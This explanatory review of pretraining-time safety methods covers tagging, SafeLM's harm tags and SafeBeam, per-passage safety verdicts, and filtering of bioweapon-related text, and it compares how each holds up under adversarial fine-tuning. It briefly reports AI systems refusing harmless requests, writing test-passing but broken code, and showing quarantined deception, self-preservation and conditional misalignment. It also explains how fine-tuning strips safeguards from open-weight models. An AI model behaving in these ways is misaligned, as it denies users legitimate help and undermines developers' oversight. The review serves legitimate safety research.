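The researchers fine-tuned the models, except those trained on code, on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. This let them measure what the models had learned separately from what the models would write. The tasks include judging whether a review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows what each method does with bad text and its average score.

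| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Score, toxicity models | Score, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Trains on it as usual | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Tags | Trains on it after a bad tag | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Leaves it out | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Trains the model to avoid it | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | 58.2 | 70.1 |
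| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight, relative to the expected score | 66.0 | 72.7 |

A network with random weights, trained only on the tasks themselves, scored 53.4. Tags evidently did little or no damage to what the model learned about language in general. In the LessWrong post, the researchers also argue that a tagged model still learns from undesirable text, since it has to model all of the data. Their mathematics supports this, but the GLUE scores are little evidence for it, because a model that had learned nothing from the toxic sentences could have scored just as well, and the filtered models scored within about a point of the tagged ones.

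Prabhumoye and colleagues ran a more relevant test, of whether models can recognise offensive text. They expected filtering to harm this ability and labels to preserve it. Both kinds of model did slightly better than ordinary ones, by 2.5% for filtering and 1.3% for their best labels. They suggest that a filtered model may do well because it assigns toxic sentences a low probability. But when they removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, performance fell by 8%. The evidence that a model must be trained on toxic text to recognise it is therefore mixed, at least for toxicity this easy to spot.

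### Tags from the start and tags added late

Most developers train a model on everything and try to correct its behaviour afterwards. To compare that practice with tagging from the start, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their pretraining and used tagged text for the rest. The score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with tags from the start, 0.0018 with tags for the last half, and 0.0023 with tags for the last tenth.

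The difference was larger under hostile prompting. On personal information, it took ten rounds of prompts to raise the early-tagged model's score to the level a late-tagged model reached after one. Even the last tenth of training is more than fine-tuning typically used at the time, which was less than 2% of the training budget, so ordinary fine-tuning might have done even worse.

The LessWrong post explains this with the Fresh Start Hypothesis, which holds that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. The researchers say they have no strong evidence for it. The models tagged late also saw less tagged text, so the advantage of early tagging could come from the amount of tagging rather than its timing. Adding two new tags to a trained model's vocabulary also made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter run.

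The early-tagged model still picked up the bad behaviour. It learned to predict bad text from the start of training, but always after a bad tag. The late-tagged model first learned that bad text can appear anywhere, and then had to learn to expect it only after the bad tag. Early tagging improves the separation between the good and bad modes.

Later work on a related method found less benefit from starting early. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the stage of training at which models saw untagged synthetic documents about how AI systems behave. Among the finished assistants, the one that received documents about good behaviour throughout pretraining had the lowest rate of misaligned answers, at 13.2%, compared with 15.2% for one that received them only in the last 1% of training. In base models, documents added towards the end had a larger effect than documents spread throughout. Documents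 and tags may well act differently, but these results are a reason not to treat the earlier finding about timing as a general rule.

### Sampling after the bad tag

Prompting a tagged model with the bad tag is the most direct way to check whether it can still write bad text. Korbak and colleagues published no such results. Their main scores and their tests with hostile prompts used only text generated after the good tag.

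When a reader of the LessWrong post asked about this, Korbak replied that the models tended to produce toxic text after the bad tag, but that the team had not systematically compared what the two modes could do. Korbak added that the threshold had been cautious. Only about the safest 5% of sentences received the good tag and the rest received the bad one, so much of the text after a bad tag is harmless.

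These proportions are the reverse of those in the invented example, and they change what the bad tag would do. Suppose that the ordinary model's score of 0.0141 is a mixture of 5% good-tag text, scoring 0.0011, and 95% bad-tag text, scoring b. Then

b = (0.0141 − 0.05 × 0.0011) / 0.95 ≈ 0.0148.

This estimate is rough because the tags apply to sentences and the scores to longer samples. But it suggests that, with the bad tag, the model is about as toxic as it would have been without any intervention. The reduction to 0.0011 would then depend almost entirely on which tag precedes the text.

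Prabhumoye and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, with up to 8.3 billion parameters. Their most successful method added a short instruction in plain English to some of the pretraining samples, marking them as toxic or non-toxic. They then gave the models about 100,000 prompts and measured how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. With the non-toxic label in front of the prompt, their models were about 61% less likely than ordinary ones to produce a toxic continuation. Without the label, the reduction was only about 7%, less than filtering achieved, so most of the improvement came from including the label in the prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues state that the toxic label would make the model generate toxic text, but they report no test of this.

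Google used the method in PaLM 2, a commercial large language model released in 2023. Korbak and colleagues note that the PaLM 2 technical report describes good results on toxicity from tagging only a fraction of the pretraining data. Similarly, about 65% of the samples carried no label in the most successful version of the NVIDIA models, so a model can evidently learn what a tag means when only some of its training data is tagged.

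The tag does not have to mention harm. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put web addresses in front of the training documents. When they began a prompt with the address of English Wikipedia, the model wrote less toxic text. The address also reduced toxicity in a model trained without the addresses, but by less. Both models had presumably learned what kind of writing to expect from an encyclopedia, and they could have learned what to expect from a more toxic website in the same way.

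#### Quarantined behaviour

More recently, researchers have deliberately trained models to have a bad mode. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models, one with 120 billion parameters, that trained on transcripts of AI systems behaving badly. This happened in midtraining, a stage between the bulk of pretraining and post-training. Each transcript is set in a context marked by a special quarantine tag, and a commentary attributes the bad behaviour to that context. If the model later trains on related material, such as risky advice, the resulting bad behaviour is supposed to stay inside the quarantine context. The researchers elicited misaligned behaviour by putting a model into quarantine mode. This applies the reversed tag on a far larger scale than in 2023, and to deception and self-preservation instead of insults. Other designs, such as the warning tag in *Safety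 Pretraining* (2025), mark unsafe text without training the model to treat it as a separate mode.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) uses a method similar to the quarantine tag in fine-tuning. The training data rewarded bad habits, such as writing code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs, and the researchers rewrote the training prompts to request those habits. In all four settings tested, the fine-tuned models then showed less of the bad habit when nobody asked for it. Wichers and colleagues describe this as preventing the model from learning the behaviour, but the evidence supports only a change in disposition, not capability, because the model still practised the behaviour in response to prompts that requested it.

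Models can also acquire a bad mode by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and fine-tuned them again on harmless data. Misalignment on standard tests fell as this training went on, but the misaligned answers came back when the conversation began with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) about coding. Someone who ran only the standard tests would have concluded that the models were fixed.

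### Training the toxicity back in

Another test would be to fine-tune a model trained with tags until it wrote toxic text without the bad tag. Korbak and colleagues did not try this with a small set of examples. They did fine-tune models on GLUE, but this could not show whether benign training has the same effect, because they replaced the part of the model that writes text with one that outputs labels.

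The closest test is an experiment in an appendix. The researchers pretrained a model on 1.6 billion tokens of tagged text, then switched to ordinary, untagged text for the second half of training and plotted the model's toxicity score along the way. They did not train a filtered model on the same text for comparison, so even a steep rise could mean that the model was relearning toxicity rather than expressing an ability it had kept. If the mathematics of tagging is a good guide, a tagged model should become toxic much sooner than a filtered one, because it would only have to learn that the toxic text it can already write no longer needs a bad tag in front.

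## Harm warnings, rewritten text and refusals in pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* introduced SafeLM, a language model that combines a tag with rewritten text and refusals. Its developers also fine-tuned finished assistants on harmless data and checked whether the assistants became more likely to help with harmful requests, which Korbak and colleagues did not test.

SafeLM has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. It is about 14 times the size of Korbak and colleagues' models and was trained on about 180 times as much text.

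### Four treatments for harmful text

The SafeLM team had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score a sample of web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, then used these scores to train and choose cheaper models to score the rest. Each page got the higher of two scores, one from a language model and one from a small classifier, because the team would rather mislabel harmless pages as harmful than miss harmful ones. One language model that the team tried and rejected mislabelled an article about motorised sunglasses this way, giving it a 4 and citing self-harm and radiation.

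The team treated harmful text in four ways:

- For pages that scored 1 to 3, a language model wrote new versions with added context, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. A web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.
- Pages that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why.
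- These conversations then became short articles about why such acts are wrong, which the team calls moral education.
- The last treatment kept the harmful text as it was and scattered a warning tag through it.

Most of these methods leave the knowledge in the training data. The team designed the rewriting to preserve facts, and a model trained on tagged text still learns to predict the harmful words. The refusals come closest to filtering, because a conversation that ends in a refusal may omit the details of the original page. But the full recipe also includes raw harmful text with tags.

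### A tag that predicts harm

Korbak and colleagues put a good or bad tag before each segment and began every answer with the good one. SafeLM has a single tag, which appears only in harmful text, at random points, and makes up 5% of the text's length (3% and 10% worked less well). The software that generates text checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next, and users don't put the tag in their prompts.

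Let y be the text so far, with no tag in it yet, and let h(y) be the chance that it comes from a harmful passage. The tag fills about one position in 20 of such passages and never appears elsewhere. A model that had learned this pattern perfectly would therefore give the tag τ a probability of

f(τ | y) ≈ 0.05 × h(y)

as the next token. If the text had an 80% chance of being harmful, the tag would get a probability of 4%. If the chance were 2%, it would get 0.1%. The model has in effect learned to detect harm, and the software can read its estimate at any point.

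SafeBeam, the search that uses this estimate, is a version of beam search, which develops several partial answers at once. At each step, SafeBeam does the following:

1. It extends each partial answer with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, it reads the probability that the tag would come next.
3. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps a fixed number of the most likely answers and repeats the process.

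Suppose SafeBeam must keep two of four candidate answers. The candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their tag probabilities are 4%, 0.1%, 3% and 0.2%, respectively. Ordinary beam search would keep the first and second. SafeBeam discards the first and third, which have the highest tag probabilities, and keeps the second and fourth.

SafeBeam always discards half of the candidates, so if all of them are harmful, it continues with those the model rates least harmful. Like the block on Korbak and colleagues' bad tag, it operates outside the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can run the model without it.

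### Which treatments reduced harmful answers

The team measured each model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it complies with, as judged by another model. Base models can't yet follow requests, so the team gave them the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The rate was 44% after ordinary pretraining and 11% after safety pretraining. Instruction tuning (training to follow requests) that included examples of refusals then brought every model's rate close to zero.

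The models differed again after the team fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ordinary model's rate rose to 38.8%, while the rate for the full SafeLM recipe was 8.4% according to the abstract of *Safety Pretraining* and 8.3% according to the body. Mathematics problems can't have taught the ordinary model to help with crimes, so its refusals must have been suppressing behaviour it could still produce.

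The table shows how the rate after mathematics training changed as the team added treatments.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All pages, untreated | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages that scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Full recipe, including tags | 8.4% |

Training on safe pages alone gave the worst result. The team attributes this to the model never having seen harmful text and so not learning how to respond to it. That may be right, but the attack success rate mainly measures disposition, so the result does not show that the safe-only model knew more about how to carry out the requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that variants of SafeLM's filtered model did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that exposure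 to bad text helps with dispositions such as toxicity but not with precise scientific knowledge.

The team also warned that training only on safe pages risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, but its tests show little sign of this. The safe-only model averaged 42.7% on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on everything.

#### Tags in pretraining and tags in fine-tuning

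The team also gave one model ordinary pretraining and added the tag only during instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, its attack success rate was about 30%, compared with roughly 8% for the model pretrained with tags. The team concludes that fine-tuning with tags does not eliminate unsafe behaviour acquired in pretraining.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of early tagging. The 8% model seems to have also been trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education, which brought the rate down to 20.0% without tags. If so, tags in pretraining lowered the rate by about 12 points, from 20.0% to 8.4%, while tags in instruction tuning lowered it by about 9 points, from 38.8% to 30%. Early tags still did better, especially relative to the starting rate, but most of the gap between the two models comes from the other treatments.

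#### Fine-tuning on harmful answers

SafeLM's low rate after mathematics training may mean that the model had little harmful behaviour to recover, or that its pretraining suppressed that behaviour more firmly than refusals alone could. The team says that "alignment is not unlearning", meaning that training after pretraining only redirects or suppresses harmful capabilities. Its own method could have the same limitation, since the full recipe trains the model on harmful text.

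Adversarial fine-tuning is a harder test. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SafeLM on 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, then tested it on requests from another collection. Its attack success rate rose above 75%, about as high as that of a model with ordinary pretraining, and still exceeded 60% with SafeBeam switched on. So few examples could not have taught the model much about the many subjects in the test, so the rise looks mostly like the recovery of capabilities that SafeLM's pretraining had only suppressed.

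Li and colleagues told the judging model to count vague answers, and even willingness to help, as successes. The test therefore shows that SafeLM's disposition changed, but not how useful its answers were, which limits what the result shows about its knowledge. The version they tested may also have lacked the tag. The base model's filename in locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, a public release by the SafeLM team, includes terms for rephrasing, refusals and moral education but not for tags. SafeBeam would help little if the model had hardly seen the tag it checks for, so the 60% figure may understate how well the full recipe works.

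Li and colleagues also found that SafeLM refused harmless requests. It declined to write a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the style was not culturally appropriate, and it would not help with an advertisement for nappies. These refusals seem to come from a broad tendency to refuse rather than from missing knowledge.

### Starting the treatments later

The SafeLM team used its treatments from the first token of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether a later start would work better. They pretrained four models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. For three of them, they introduced the treated data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens and used only safe pages until then. They trained the fourth only on safe pages.

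The best starting point depended on how the models generated text.

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| Automatically optimised jailbreaks | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the safe-only base model was the least safe of the four, which agrees with the SafeLM team's result. Sam and colleagues treat this model as equivalent to the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, but the filters had different purposes. O'Brien and colleagues removed one narrow body of scientific knowledge and tested whether their models had that knowledge, whereas Sam and colleagues removed harmful text in general and tested whether their models would comply with harmful requests.

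Sam and colleagues suggest that a later start may have an advantage because a model absorbs safety training more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language. SafeBeam, by contrast, needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and they suggest that a model strengthens this link throughout training if it sees the tag from the start. They did not test either hypothesis.

They also acknowledge that timing and quantity changed together, because a model that started earlier saw more rewritten text and more refusals. They reply that the safest model was not always the one with the most treated data, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. This argument fits the results for ordinary sampling, where intermediate start times did best, although more treated data could also help up to a point and then do harm. In most of the SafeBeam results, however, the earliest start was best and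 also supplied the most tagged text, so the argument doesn't apply. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give every model the same amount of treated data at different times.

#### How clearly the models separate harmful text

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' activations to tell safe web pages from harmful ones. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful page as more harmful than a random safe one. Probes on the last layer scored highest when the model had trained with tags from the start. Without tags, an earlier start helped only slightly.

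The most heavily treated model separated harmful text from safe text most clearly, which would not be expected if the treatments had worked by making the models ignorant of harmful text. The training made the difference easier to read from the activations, as SafeBeam requires. A good probe score does not prove that a model could write detailed harmful instructions. Stronger evidence that the tagged models kept their harmful knowledge comes from their training, which included predicting the harmful text itself.

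The confound affects the probe results too, because the model with the earliest tags also saw the most tags. Either the timing or the number of tags could explain the improvement, but neither explanation involves the model losing any capability.

Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, also suggest that the treatments added information. The model treated from the start scored 12.7%, compared with 6.0% for the safe-only model. But this evidence is weak, because the equivalent treatments lowered the TriviaQA score from 34.6% to 33.3% in the SafeLM team's own experiments.

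Suppression is therefore the best interpretation of the results after mathematics training. A model has a durable tendency to refuse if it was trained on harmful text and its activations clearly distinguish such text, but it still refuses after fine-tuning on harmless data. This tendency is valuable to a company whose customers fine-tune its models for ordinary purposes, but it protects much less against someone who deliberately trains the model on harmful answers.

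### A safety verdict after every passage

Li and colleagues tested SafeLM as a comparison for their own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining. For their method, they split each pretraining document into passages of up to about 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible. After each passage, they inserted a small safety classifier's verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", with a category such as violence if it was unsafe. An unsafe verdict came with an end-of-document marker, so that the model would learn to stop writing there. Post-training used the same format and added a verdict on the user's request at the start of each answer.

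They criticise SafeLM for placing its tags at random. A tag may come before the harmful words it is supposed to mark, so the model doesn't learn to judge what it has just written. They argue that SafeLM therefore depends on SafeBeam, while a model that gives regular verdicts can stop itself under ordinary sampling. The criticism is fair if the model is meant to monitor itself. But random placement has an advantage for SafeBeam, which needs an estimate of harm at every token, not only at the end of a passage.

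Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. On the SafeLM team's test for base models, verdicts reduced the attack success rate from 9.89% to 2.92%. Their ordinary base model's 9.89% was already lower than the 11% for the SafeLM team's safety-pretrained model, so attack success rates from different studies are not comparable, even on the same test.

The benefit in the base model disappeared after ordinary post-training. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, a model trained without verdicts in either stage complied with 64.2% of requests. A model with verdicts in pretraining but not in post-training complied with 65.5%. Verdicts in post-training alone lowered the rate to 17.7%, and verdicts in both stages lowered it to 7.5%. Post-training without verdicts evidently ended the model's habit of checking, and the model could still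 give the harmful answers that this habit had prevented.

Training on verdicts during pretraining did make the models better at recognizing unsafe answers. Models trained on verdicts in both pretraining and post-training caught 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for models that learned to give verdicts only in post-training. They also retained this behavior better under adversarial fine-tuning.

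#### When the developer loses control

Verdicts protected the models well against fine-tuning as long as the developer controlled the process. The developer could mix about 30 of its own examples into a customer's training data and start each answer with the marker that opens a verdict. The table compares this with an open release, where the developer can do neither.

| Further training | Developer keeps control | Open release |
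|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.00% | 20.75% |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 7.00% | 79.50% |

Li and colleagues say that their method fails in the open setting. Once the model stopped giving verdicts, it answered harmful requests about as readily as SafeLM and the ordinary model did after the same kind of training. Relearning can't explain the rise to 20.75% after mathematics training.

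#### Harmful answers from harmless facts

These attack success rates depend on a model's willingness to answer as well as its knowledge, so they can't show whether it has lost a capability. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented drugs and health outcomes and counting only correct answers to harmful questions as successes. They trained models with 135 million parameters on simple statements. Some started with a drug and gave its effect, while others started with an effect and gave a drug that causes it. Only statements that started with a harmful effect counted as harmful, because they tell a reader how to hurt someone, so a warning that a drug causes heart failure was allowed.

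After the model was pretrained and instruction-tuned, the researchers tried to get harmful answers from it by beginning its answer or by fine-tuning it on harmless statements that also went from effect to cause.

| Treatment of the pretraining data | Success when the researchers began the answer | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite harmful statements as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
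| Remove every mention of a harmful effect | Near zero | Near zero |
| Remove harmful statements and add verdicts | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing the harmful statements did not remove the capability, because the models could work out many of the answers by reversing the permitted ones. The models did not relearn the harmful answers during fine-tuning, since the fine-tuning data contained none of them. Rewriting the statements left even more of the knowledge accessible, because a warning that names a drug and its harmful effect still states the fact.

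The models trained with verdicts saw the same facts as the models in the first row, so their much lower rates most likely reflect suppression. Only the strictest filter came close to removal. It also reduced accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%, which Li and colleagues count as a serious loss of usefulness. But some of those questions were about what harmful drugs do, and the filter was designed to delete those facts, so part of the loss is an intended effect of the filtering.

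## Removing biology text related to biological weapons

The strictest filter that Li and colleagues tested came close to removing a capability, but they tried it only on very small models and simple sentences about invented drugs. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on real scientific text, with models about 50 times larger. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, one on a full collection of text and the others on the same collection after a filter had removed documents related to biological weapons. The models had the same design and training settings, so the team could attribute differences in their knowledge to the filter.

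O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions and tested only base models, which had no refusal training. The scores therefore don't depend on whether a model refuses to answer, unlike the attack success rates in the SafeLM experiments.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion made up a final phase, in which half the tokens came from new web pages and most of the rest from academic text and question-and-answer examples. The team used more science in this phase than usual because a filter can make a visible difference only if the unfiltered model has learned some of the subject. The filtered models trained on a few documents twice to make up for those the filter removed.

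### A keyword list and a classifier

The filter has two stages:

1. Software checks each document against a list of about 6,000 technical terms. Another language model had extracted these from papers that the makers of the WMDP benchmark had labelled as close to the hazardous subject. A document with fewer than two of the terms stays in the training data, and more than 90% of documents pass at this point.
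2. A small classifier reads each remaining document and estimates the probability that it belongs to the target subject. Documents above a threshold are out.

The team concentrated on two versions. The "strong filter" removed every document that the keyword list caught, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak filter" did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The team replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword list had caught but the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still read about as much science.

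Filtering took little computation compared with training. Running both stages on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model. The weak filter took 0.61%. About 70% of the larger total went to preparing the classifier, mainly to generating examples for it to learn from. A developer only has to do this preparation once, so filtering's share should shrink in a bigger training run.

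Much of what the keyword list removed was probably harmless. In another version, the team removed only documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be on the subject. These made up 0.94% of the main-phase documents, about a ninth of what the keyword list removed. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they were surprised by how little the models' performance fell. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the strongly filtered one 43.2% and the weakly filtered one 44.8%.

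The weakly filtered model even averaged higher than the unfiltered one on MMLU and three other general tests, 57.9% to 56.1%. Nearly all of that gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Scores on that test rose by 8 to 10 points after some unrelated fine-tuning, so the gain is probably weak evidence about the effect of filtering.

Whether filtering removes a capability depends more on the relevant documents the filter misses than on the harmless ones it catches. On a set of labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of those on the target subject. Most of these were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, and the only ordinary web pages in the set were ones the list had already caught, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how much relevant web text the list missed. The finished models' knowledge of the subject is better evidence.

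### Questions that a model can guess

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 four-option questions. The questions test a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and many are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%. The team also gave three larger models the answer options without the questions, and these models scored between 50% and 55%. A model could therefore score 40% on this benchmark without knowing anything about the subject.

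The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left a harder subset of 868.

Second, they hid the options. In this version the model sees only the question, and software works out how likely the model would be to write each of the four answers. For an answer *a* with |*a*| units of text, the score is

s(a) = (1/|a|) · log P(a | question),

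and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by length stops short answers from winning merely because they contain fewer words. Since the model never sees the answers side by side, it can't pick one by comparing them. The team left out questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, and kept 1,076.

| Model | All questions | The 405 easily guessed questions | Harder subset | No options shown |
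|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

When they weren't shown the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Random guessing on 1,076 questions would score between about 22.4% and 27.6% in 95% of attempts, and both filtered models scored within that range.

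On the harder subset, the filtered models scored about nine points above chance, which is too much to be luck. They may have learned some of the subject from documents that the filter missed. But the subset still contains questions that one or two of the three guessing models answered correctly without seeing the question. The best of the three scored 54.67% on all 1,273 questions, which is 696 correct answers. Subtracting the 405 that the team dropped leaves 291 correct out of 868, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% and 26.8% for the other two. So a model that never saw the questions could score about as well on the harder subset as the filtered models did. The guessing models were much larger and may have been better at guessing, but together with the chance-level scores in the last column, these results suggest that most of the nine points came from guessing.

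The choice of filter made little difference. Models trained with all four combinations of one-stage and two-stage filtering across the two training phases scored between 34% and 37% on the harder subset, and between 24% and 27% with no options shown. The classifier could evidently return many harmless documents to the training data without returning much of the harmful knowledge.

#### Practice with the question format

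Another possible explanation for the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models is that the filter also removed biology quizzes. A model trained on fewer such questions might do worse on them even if it had learned the same biology.

O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, after running the keyword filter over them. If lack of practice had held the filtered model back, it should have gained more than the unfiltered one. Both gained about two points on the harder subset. The unfiltered model went from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%, so the gap stayed at nearly ten points. (The unfiltered model's starting score differs slightly from the one in the table, a reminder not to read much into differences of less than a point.)

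This control is also relevant to suppression, because such practice can help a model retrieve facts it has already learned. Here, the practice elicited no more knowledge from the filtered model than from the unfiltered one.

### Circuit breaking

For comparison, the team took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that earlier tests had found to be among the hardest to undo. Circuit breaking works on the model's activations. Let h(x) be the original model's activations on a text x, and h′(x) the activations after the method has changed the model. Training has two aims:

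- on harmless text, keep h′(x) close to h(x), so that the model behaves as before;
- on hazardous text, push h′(x) towards a right angle to h(x), so that h(x) · h′(x) = 0.

Two directions at right angles have no component along each other, so the later layers no longer get the signal they need to produce a sensible answer. The changes are in small matrices added to the original weights. This looks much like the "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues described, since the model learned the subject in pretraining and the added matrices interfere with its use of that knowledge.

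The team also tested a version with latent adversarial training. In this method, an algorithm alters the model's activations to try to provoke the unwanted behaviour, and the model is trained to avoid that behaviour despite the changes. The two versions performed about equally well overall.

Before any further training, circuit breaking and filtering gave similar results. Circuit-broken models scored slightly lower on multiple-choice questions, and filtered models scored slightly lower when no options were shown. Neither method reduced general ability much. Circuit breaking better resisted prompts that included solved examples, while filtering did better on average against text that an algorithm had optimised to draw out correct answers. Someone limited to prompting these models would have had no good reason to think that only one kind had learned the subject.

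### Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, with no biology papers added, for more than 10,000 steps. The scores of the models with circuit breaking rose quickly and the safeguard soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

The articles can't have taught the circuit-broken models the answers, because the filtered models were given the same articles and learned nothing useful from them. The articles are also unlikely to have worked by repairing general damage, since circuit breaking had done little. The recovered knowledge had been in the models all along, so circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

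The filtered models' failure to recover the capability is the clearest sign of removal in the study. Such a failure is usually weak evidence, but the same training had just reversed suppression in models of the same size and design. Nothing in the filtered models' training had taught them to hide an answer, so there was no obvious suppression to reverse.

The result also matters in practice because people often fine-tune open-weight models on their own harmless data. If a model was protected with circuit breaking, they could restore the hazardous knowledge without meaning to, or even noticing.

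The test doesn't show how complete the removal was. A filtered model that had picked up a few facts from stray documents would also have scored the same before and after. The scores with no options shown put some limit on how much the model knew, since a model that knew many of the answers would have beaten chance.

### Fine-tuning on the target subject

In the adversarial version of the test, the team fine-tuned the models on the source of the WMDP benchmark's questions, a collection of 24,453 papers compiled by the benchmark's makers. The longest runs lasted 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens.

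Every model's score rose. The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of the training. The filtered models improved more gradually and were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end.

These two rises have different causes. Training on harmless articles had already restored the knowledge in the models with circuit breaking, so their quick return here is mostly recovery. The filtered models were trained on papers that contained the answers, many of which were presumably absent from their earlier training. A model with no knowledge of the subject would also have improved, so the filtered models' rise is consistent with relearning and doesn't count against removal.

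It isn't strong evidence for removal either. The test directly measures tamper resistance, and the team set a fairly easy standard, since a filtered model passes if it stays below the unfiltered one, even if it has made up most of the difference. The team also stopped before the filtered models caught up, so they did not measure how much training that would take, as Rathi and Radford did for medical text. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the released models in much shorter runs and dispute that a filtered model's slower progress shows removal. Their objection does not affect the chance-level scores or the results on Wikipedia articles.

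In the published conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether their main test, fine-tuning on the WMDP papers, was demanding enough. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on the 80,000 removed documents that the classifier had rated most relevant. For the same number of tokens, these documents raised scores less than the WMDP papers did, so the main test was the harder one, at least on this benchmark.

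#### How much training is 305 million tokens?

That is a lot of training compared with earlier research. The paper lists ten earlier studies that tried to extract this kind of biology knowledge from a safeguarded model, and the longest run among them was 3,000 steps. Safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The paper bases its claim that filtering is more than ten times as resistant as the alternatives on this comparison.

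O'Brien and colleagues call this much fine-tuning "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. It uses about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining. They point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computing power, code and skill to run more, and that a few thousand extra steps would cost very little.

They put more weight on the difficulty of getting good data. WMDP's makers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and produced only a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous text. Assembling truly hazardous text might take rarer expertise. This is plausible, but the $200,000 included writing the test questions, which someone retraining a model wouldn't need. The team also acknowledges that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to what a model can learn from it. So the experiment shows how filtered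 models respond to a certain amount of good data, but it remains uncertain how hard it would be for a misuser to get that data.

### Higher scores without more knowledge

A model that has learned false information might resist fine-tuning better than one that only lacks the facts. The team tested this by having Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. One set contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other kept the subject of each passage but filled it with misplaced school-level cell biology, which made the text partly nonsensical. The team then mixed these documents into the final phase of training for strongly filtered models.

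Training on the false documents didn't work. It seemed to slow the models' learning slightly during adversarial fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests it gave no benefit, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the subject the documents were meant to confuse them about.

False statements shouldn't teach models true facts, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the language of biology, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced unrelated errors, when a model would need a consistent false account to believe it. Earlier work at Anthropic gave models false beliefs through synthetic documents, so the method may have failed here because of how the team made its documents.

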